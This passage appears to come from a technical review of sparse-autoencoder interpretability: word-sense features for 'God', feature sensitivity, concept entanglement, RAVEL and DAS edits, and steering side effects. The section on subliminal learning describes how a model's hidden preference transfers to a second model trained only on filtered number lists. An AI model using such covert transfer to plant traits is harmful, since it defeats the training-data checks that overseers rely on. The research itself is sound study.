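Suppressing features with this method was more selective than suppressing coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. With a cruder method that sets the relevant units to zero, suppressing features was more selective in only 19 of 40. For news topics, the cruder method also raised perplexity by 16.9 with coordinates and by 4.8 with the larger dictionary. A feature that separates categories by its strength is therefore useful only if the edit takes that strength into account.

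Average separability also correlated at 0.77 with how selective the gentler edits were. This figure combines features and the models' own coordinates, so part of it could reflect the general difference between the two.

### Features that stay silent

A feature with a high separability score can still miss examples of its concept. In the first table, feature C is never active on exclamations, but it misses 40 prayers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) developed a test for such misses in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. They collect 15 short texts that activate a feature and ask GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activate it.

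The method doesn't use a written description of the feature, so a bad description can't make a good feature look insensitive. For example, suppose a feature responds only to prayers but its description says "mentions of God". A language model writing test sentences from that description might include exclamations like "oh my God", and the feature would correctly not respond to them.

Researchers tested a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features scored well, but some that seemed easy to interpret did not. Of 1,347 features with a high score on an automatic interpretability test, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, including 23 that responded to no more than a fifth.

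To check that the generated texts were fair tests, the researchers asked people to compare them with real examples that activated the feature, without saying which were which. People judged 79% of the generated texts that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples. Only one of the 62 failed texts seemed unrelated, so the failures were usually texts that fit the feature's apparent concept.

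These results cover only the features that were easiest to test. Tian and colleagues kept 2,061 of the 10,000 features they started with. They excluded any feature with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens of text. If the "guitar god" sense occurred once in 10 million tokens, as in the earlier example, a feature for it would almost never qualify.

They also excluded features that often became inactive when they shortened their examples to ten tokens on either side of the word. A feature that activated on the monster only when Tokyo was mentioned two sentences earlier would be excluded at this step. Shortening the examples also tests whether a feature is robust to the loss of more distant context, and many features failed this test.

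Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, across seven kinds of autoencoder, but Fereidouni and colleagues found that separability rose with dictionary size. These findings are compatible because a feature in a larger dictionary may respond to fewer wrong examples while also missing more of the right ones. Absorption causes such misses when a general "religion" feature becomes inactive on "God" because a more specific feature activates instead.

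Sensitivity measures whether a feature responds to new text similar to its top examples, which a list of those examples can't show, but it doesn't reveal whether the feature also responds to other senses. If all 15 examples of a God feature were prayers, the language model would write ten more prayers, and the test would not show whether the feature also responded to "Oh God". Researchers could also ask the model for sentences that use the same word in a different sense. The feature should respond to the new prayers and ignore the new exclamations.

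### One French word over 125 years

Matthews, Dubreuil and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling language change*, studied the French word "indigène". It can describe a native plant, but under French colonial rule it also became a legal category for colonial subjects. The researchers collected 210,305 sentences containing the word from books published between 1825 and 1950. They used CamemBERT, a French model that reads in both directions, to compute a vector for "indigène" in each sentence, then trained autoencoders on only these vectors.

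This avoids much of the problem with spelling because every vector comes from the same word, in the singular or plural, so features that encode word identity are of little use to the autoencoder. An autoencoder trained only on vectors from "God" would have the same advantage, although its features might not match those of one trained on general text.

Matthews and colleagues found that features for botanical uses became less common after 1875, while features for colonial policy and administration became more common, as they had expected from the history of French colonial law. The average vectors for each 25-year period were almost identical by cosine similarity, so the change was visible only in the features.

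Some features also stayed active when the text changed. One for "the indigenous question", a phrase from colonial debates, was active on "question indigène", on "problème indigène", and on copies in which scanning errors had broken up the words, so it evidently didn't depend on one exact string.

The feature labels are less reliable than the overall trend. GPT-4o wrote a description of each feature, and a smaller model used it to predict whether the feature would be active on each of six sentences. Of the 4,096 features in the best dictionary, 281 passed, meaning the model got all six right. Random yes-or-no answers would be all correct once in 64 attempts, so about 64 features would have passed by chance. Testing more sentences per feature would reduce such chance passes. The trend for plants is more reliable, because the researchers checked every feature with "plant" in its description,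 and each was either declining or rare throughout.

Many of these features correspond to a topic rather than a sense. One was active on discussions of French beet sugar, which writers called "indigenous" to distinguish it from colonial sugar. Another concerned local priests in Chinese missions. In both cases "indigenous" means roughly "local", so a dictionary might list one sense where the autoencoder has two features. Whether this counts as an error depends on where one draws the line between senses.

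### People disagree about where senses divide

PS-Eval treats the labels in Word-in-Context as correct, but some are debatable. For example, the dataset counts "space" as having the same sense when it refers to an open piece of land in the jungle and to a gap between someone's teeth. PS-Eval would therefore penalise an autoencoder that separated the two uses, but the same autoencoder would gain a point if the labels were finer.

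Lexicographers disagree too, and often did on the hardest items in Philippov and colleagues' test. Such disagreement limits how much a score can mean. Suppose two annotators disagree on one pair in five. A feature dictionary that matched one annotator perfectly would score 80% against the other, and nobody could say which score was right. That 20-point gap is much larger than the difference in PS-Eval between a dictionary of 49,152 features and one twice as large, which was about one percentage point.

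Researchers could restrict a test to pairs of uses that several people label the same way, but this would remove the cases in which senses are hard to separate. They could instead collect ratings of how related the two uses are, as RAW-C does on a scale from 1 to 5. A good set of features should overlap more for the God of Abraham and Zeus than for the God of Abraham and the start of "Godzilla".

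Some uses of "God" have no single right label, even in full context. The title of Alexander's post begins "God Help Us", which a reader could take as an exclamation, a joke or the wording of a prayer. If a feature for the deity were weakly active on this phrase, that wouldn't clearly be an error.

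## What else changes when one concept is changed?

Two concepts can be linked even if they share no word. Passages about God often mention heaven, so a model that detects the deity may also activate its representation of heaven. A model with limited capacity might also store unrelated concepts, such as the deity and tennis, in overlapping directions.

A probe can't always tell these links apart. Suppose the deity's direction is (1, 0), and a probe for a second concept gives a reading of 0.6 at the word "God":

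| Cause of the link | Second concept's direction | Vector at "God" | Second concept's reading | Deity's reading once the second concept is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association with heaven | (0, 1) | (1, 0.6) | 0.6 | 1 |
| Overlap with tennis | (0.6, 0.8) | (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.64 |

Removing a concept here means subtracting the part of the vector that lies along its direction. In the first row, (1, 0.6) becomes (1, 0), and the deity component is unchanged. In the second row, (1, 0) becomes (1, 0) − 0.6·(0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, −0.48). Removing tennis weakens the deity component by about a third, even though tennis was never present.

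Real cases can mix the two causes. In Prieto and colleagues' small network, "December" and "Christmas" had overlapping directions because they often appear together.

### Religion and violence

Simbeck and Mahran (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability with SAEs*, looked for links between religion and violence in GPT-2, three Gemma 2 models and Llama-3.1-8B. They wrote short sentences for Christianity, Islam, Judaism, Hinduism and Buddhism, such as "This is the Quran" and "This is a church", and prompts about violence with words such as "terrorist" and "extremist". For each prompt, they collected the 20 most active features from Neuronpedia, then counted how many of each religion's features also appeared for violence.

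To compare models, they divided each count by the model's average over the five religions and multiplied by 100:

| Model | Features Islam shares with violence | Features each other religion shares | Index for Islam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 45 | 36 to 37 | 117 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22 | 17 | 122 |
| Gemma 2 9B, tuned to follow instructions | 28 | 24 to 27 | 110 |
| GPT-2 | 42 | 35 to 38 | 113 |
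| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 10 to 11 | 109 |

Islam has the highest count in every model. If the religions were interchangeable and the models independent, the probability of this happening by chance would be 1 in 3,125. But three of the models belong to the same family and all five received the same prompts, so the evidence is weaker than that. In Llama, Islam leads by a single feature.

The published counts are also inconsistent. Simbeck and Mahran report that all the religious prompts combined activated only 18 different features in Gemma 2 9B, but each prompt should have returned 20, and Islam alone shares 22 features with violence. At least one of these counts must measure something other than what the paper describes.

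The researchers also searched the texts that most strongly activate each religion's features for twelve crime-related words, such as "terrorism" and "shooting", but the results were less consistent. Islam had the largest share of matching texts in the three Gemma models, with 3.46% in the instruction-tuned one compared with 2.44% for Christianity. Hinduism had the largest share in GPT-2 (7.13%) and Llama (4.44%).

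Shared features could mean that the model has merged the two concepts, that it has learned a stereotype, or that the two appear in similar contexts. Complete merging seems unlikely, since over 90% of the texts for Islam's features contain none of the crime words. Similar contexts could explain much of the overlap. A feature for news from the Middle East might be active on both "Quran" and "extremist" without representing violence. If the violence prompts also began with "This is", features for that phrase would add to every religion's count.

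Simbeck and Mahran cite separate evidence of stereotypes in what models write. Abid and colleagues reported in 2021 that models associated "Muslim" with "terrorist" and "Jewish" with "money". But the feature counts don't show that the shared features cause such associations.

One could test whether a model's stereotype of Muslims as violent can be separated from its knowledge of Islam by disabling the features that only Islam shares with violence. If the model then wrote fewer violent continuations about Muslims but still answered questions about Islam correctly, the two would be separable. If it also lost facts about Islam, they would be harder to separate. If neither changed, the features probably reflect context or have backups elsewhere in the model.

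### Owls and numbers

Some links between concepts look too arbitrary to have come from text, as stereotypes do. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning. They told one model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers, discarded any list that contained anything else, and trained a second model on the rest. The second model became more likely to answer "owl" when asked for its favourite animal.

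That same year, *It's Owl in the Numbers* by Zur, Loftus and colleagues proposed that this happens because the output layer can't set every token's logit independently. Making "owl" more likely may therefore make an unrelated number more likely too, and vice versa.

Suppose the output vectors for "owl" and "087" each have length 1 and their dot product is 0.3. If the instruction to love owls pushes the final vector 5 units towards "owl", the logit of "087" rises by 1.5. That makes "087" about 4.5 times as likely relative to a number with no link to owls. In a list of 30,000 numbers, it might appear about 130 times instead of 30. Training the second model on this list would make "087" more likely, and the same overlap would make "owl" more likely too.

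Zur and colleagues looked for numbers linked to animals by telling a Qwen model to love an animal, asking for its favourite and checking which number tokens had the highest probability. In the reverse test, telling the model to love the number 23 raised the probability of "cat" from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, whereas subliminal learning had worked for only 7. For most animals, the linked numbers were also unusually common in the number lists written by a model told to love that animal.

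However, another of their tests suggests that this isn't the full explanation. If the linked numbers are unlikely tokens, excluding unlikely tokens should stop the transfer. When the researchers excluded tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%, but the effect didn't disappear.

Schrodi and colleagues (2025) found a different source for the effect. According to the summary of their work in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the transfer depends on the tokens in the lists where the two models would make different predictions. When Schrodi and colleagues left these tokens out of the training loss, the effect disappeared. They also argue that the transfer doesn't require a general link between tokens.

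*Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) tested the proposed overlap using 18 animals and 1,110 number tokens in two Llama 3.1 models. If overlapping output vectors explain the link between numbers and animals, numbers whose vectors are more similar to an animal's should raise that animal's probability more. The average correlation was only 0.188 in the 8-billion-parameter model and 0.108 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The higher figure corresponds to about 4% of the variation.

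Layers before the output also affect the answer. Velmurugan copied the vector at the answer position from one number prompt into another, halfway through the model. On a scale where 1 means the answer follows the copied vector completely, the larger model scored 0.77 and the smaller one 0.04. So the larger model's answer was largely determined by the halfway point, even though its output vectors predicted that answer less well. These experiments used prompts, so they can't show what happens during training.

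Nief and colleagues studied the training itself. Researchers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which leaves the original weights W₀ alone and learns a limited change to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·B·A

A and B are narrow tables of weights. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can use, and α sets the size of the change. The transfer was weak at very low or very high ranks, and strongest at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights without LoRA.

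The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. After training at rank 32 with Qwen's usual system prompt, the model named wolves 50.4% of the time when tested with that prompt but only 12.9% of the time without one, compared with a baseline of 8.9%. The model's output vectors don't change with the prompt, so overlap between them can't explain this difference by itself.

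Linked tokens may still contribute to transfer in some models, but they don't seem to be enough to cause it. In Llama 3.1, Velmurugan found a weak link between animals and numbers, but Nief and colleagues found no transfer.

### Moving Paris to Japan

RAVEL tests whether one fact about an entity can be changed in a model without changing others. To make the model place Paris in Japan but still treat its language as French, Huang and colleagues would replace part of the vector for Paris with the matching part of the vector for Tokyo. The test would also suit concepts such as God in the sense of the deity.

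One method, Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), learns which part to replace. If h is the vector for Paris and h′ the vector for Tokyo, the replacement is:

new h = h − WᵀW·h + WᵀW·h′

The rows of W are perpendicular directions of length 1. The researchers adjust them until the replacement changes the answer in the intended way. Suppose each vector has one number for country and one for language, with (2, 3) for Paris and (−1, −2) for Tokyo. If W is (1, 0), the replacement gives Paris the country number from Tokyo and leaves its language number unchanged, producing (−1, 3).

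If later layers read the language along (0.6, 0.8), changing the country number also changes the language reading. That reading is 3.6 for Paris and −2.2 for Tokyo. Changing only Paris's country number to Tokyo's lowers the reading from 3.6 to 1.8, almost a third of the way to Tokyo's value.

These are the results for the country of cities that the researchers hadn't used in training, with Llama2-7B:

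| Method | Cause: the country changes | Iso: other facts stay the same | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 70.0% | 40.4% | 55.2% |
| DAS | 83.8% | 30.1% | 57.0% |
| Multi-task DAS | 65.6% | 82.7% | 74.2% |

DAS was the best at changing the country, but in most cases it also changed other facts. Multi-task DAS is trained both to change the country and to keep the other facts the same, so it is somewhat less effective at changing the country but affects the other answers less.

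The Iso score is an average over continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone, so it doesn't show how often the language stayed the same. If the other four facts stayed the same 95% of the time, an average of 82.7% would mean the language did so only about a third of the time. Huang and colleagues report that country and language was among the hardest pairs to separate, and that even multi-task DAS couldn't isolate them. The difficult pairs were the same for all five methods that used labelled examples, which suggests the difficulty lies in the model or the questions more than in any one method.

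Some of these failures may not come from shared storage. A model could store country and language separately but work out the language partly from the country. Changing Paris's country to Japan would then make "Japanese" a reasonable answer. The answer format can also link two attributes. With DAS, changing a city's continent also changed its time zone 62% of the time, but the test uses time zone names such as "Asia/Shanghai", so a new continent changes the first word of the answer.

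The layer also matters. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An intervention that fails in an early layer might therefore succeed in a later one.

### Autoencoder features against other methods

The autoencoder's average was higher for country than for four of the other five facts about cities. Replacing the features for a city's language changed the answer only 5% of the time and left other facts unchanged 91.8% of the time. The average of these two figures, 48.4%, is slightly below the 50% that a replacement with no effect would get. Across all the kinds of entity Huang and colleagues tested, the autoencoder scored 48.6% and multi-task DAS scored 60.1%.

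Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the features. They trained the autoencoder without labels, then used a classifier to find the features that best predicted each fact. A feature that predicts a city's language well may not be one the model uses to answer questions about it.

*SAEBench* therefore chose features differently, by training a mask to select those whose replacement gave the best Cause and Iso scores. Matryoshka autoencoders, which nest small dictionaries inside larger ones, did best. To show what a fully supervised method could achieve, the paper also tested multi-task DAS combined with a mask, which scored 0.87. That score isn't comparable with those for Llama2-7B because the model and the selection of questions differ.

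Autoencoders with more than 400 active features per token tended to do better on this test, although researchers usually prefer 20 to 200. *SAEBench* suggests that too few active features may force one feature to carry several concepts. Such a feature could be easy to label but poorly suited to changing one concept at a time.

RAVEL can also make a scattered concept look well isolated. Suppose ten features represent the deity. Turning one up may be enough to make the model write about God, but turning it off leaves nine others. For this reason, *SAEBench* includes two tests that set features to zero. In one, the researchers train a classifier to recognise professions from biographies in which profession and gender are correlated, so it learns to use both. They then disable a few gender features and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions alone. As the dictionary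 grew, results got worse for most kinds of autoencoder but generally improved for Matryoshka autoencoders.

Later benchmarks still use the RAVEL questions. *MIB* (2025) uses a city's country, continent and language, including the difficult pair. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) applies multi-task DAS to Llama-3.1-8B to isolate a city's language from five other facts.

Another kind of test measures how well a method steers a model's answers towards a chosen concept. *AxBench* (2025) found that even simple methods did this better than sparse autoencoders. Jørgensen and Hansen partly rebutted this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026). They used supervision to select and label the autoencoder features, and came close to the benchmark's LoRA result. They also found that having few active features may not be crucial for steering, which fits the *SAEBench* result.

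So the features themselves may be more useful than the early comparisons suggested, but researchers seem to need labelled examples to find the right ones. It would be risky to choose a feature for an experiment on "God" just because Neuronpedia's automatic label describes it as religious. Steering well towards a concept also doesn't show that the method leaves related concepts unchanged.

### Side effects of adding a direction

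To steer a model towards a concept, researchers often add a direction to its activation vectors. One way to find the direction is to average the vectors for texts with the concept and subtract the average for texts without it. The result can include other concepts that occur in the same texts. Suppose the average values for deity, church and formal style are (1, 0.6, 0.8) in religious texts and (0, 0.1, 0.2) in other texts. The difference is (1, 0.5, 0.6), so adding it to steer towards deity also makes the text more formal and more about church.

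Pairs of sentences that differ only in the intended concept would avoid much of this. However, even a direction that represents only the deity can affect unrelated concepts if their directions overlap with it. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64. Adding 10 units along the deity direction would change the reading for a typical unrelated concept by about 0.16, which may do little harm.

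But a model may store many concepts, and some overlap more than others. If it stored a million concepts as random directions, and a concept counted as present above a cut-off of 0.5, adding 5 units of one concept would push almost no unrelated concepts over the cut-off, while adding 10 units would push about 700 over it. Side effects can therefore appear quite suddenly as researchers add more of a concept.

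Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, reviewed more than 130 papers on steering and related methods. They conclude that these methods tend not to reduce a model's abilities much, but they list preserving general abilities and controlling several concepts at once among the unsolved problems.

A small drop in general ability wouldn't rule out damage to a closely related concept. An exam in maths, law and biology might contain no questions about Zeus, so a model could keep its score and still confuse him with the God of monotheism. In their suppression experiments, Fereidouni and colleagues checked other categories as well as perplexity, but they only removed concepts and didn't add any.

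Subliminal learning is a case where a side effect of adding something to a model has been measured. The second model was trained only to match the number lists, but its favourite animal changed too. For most ranks below 64, Nief and colleagues reproduced most of this change using only the strongest component of each weight update. Copying the MLP outputs from the trained model into an untrained one also produced the same preference at many positions in the prompt, though not at the last token.

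Training all the weights on the same kind of list didn't produce the preference, so the side effect depended on how the researchers changed the model as well as on what it had already learned. If researchers tried to change the deity sense of "God" without affecting the exclamation and failed, the method could likewise be the cause, so they would need to try more than one.

### An experiment on "God"

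Ait Hou and Hwa's edits tested whether changing one sense of a word affected the other. A similar experiment on "God" would also have to check related concepts and words that only share its spelling. Suppose researchers want to weaken the idea of a single creator. They would have to decide in advance which answers should change:

| Text before the model's next word | Desired result |
|---|---|
| She believed that the world was made by God, who | Changes |
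| She believed that the world was made by the Almighty, who | Changes |
| Oh God, I've lost my | Stays the same |
| In Greek myth, the god of war is | Stays the same |
| The Tokyo monster God | Still predicts "zilla" |

The second row tests whether the intervention affects the concept and not just the word "God". If only the first row changed, the intervention might have weakened only the model's response to the word. The fourth row needs particular care because Ares and the God of monotheism are both supernatural beings. An intervention that weakens the idea of a supernatural being should affect both, but one aimed at the idea of a single creator should not affect Ares.

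In each text, the cue for which sense is meant must come before "God", since otherwise no intervention at that token could affect only one sense. The researchers should apply the same intervention at "God" in the monster sentence as in the first row, even if they expect it to have no effect. Applying it only to religious texts would overstate how well it isolates the religious sense.

Researchers would need to test each row on many sentences that they hadn't used to find the intervention. They should report the rows separately, since a perfect score for Godzilla could hide damage to the other gods. Adding random directions of the same length would show how much changes under any disturbance of that size. They should also try several strengths, because an intervention that leaves the exclamation intact might be too weak to change the deity either.

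To help explain any side effects, the experiment could also test words associated with the deity, such as "church" and "heaven", and unrelated words, such as "tennis" and "tax". Changes to the associated words alone would point to associations learned from text. Scattered changes to the unrelated words, beyond those caused by altering random directions, would suggest that the model stores unrelated concepts in overlapping directions. Repeating the experiment on a wider model could help to test this, because overlap between unrelated directions should shrink as the number of dimensions grows, while the association between God and heaven should remain.
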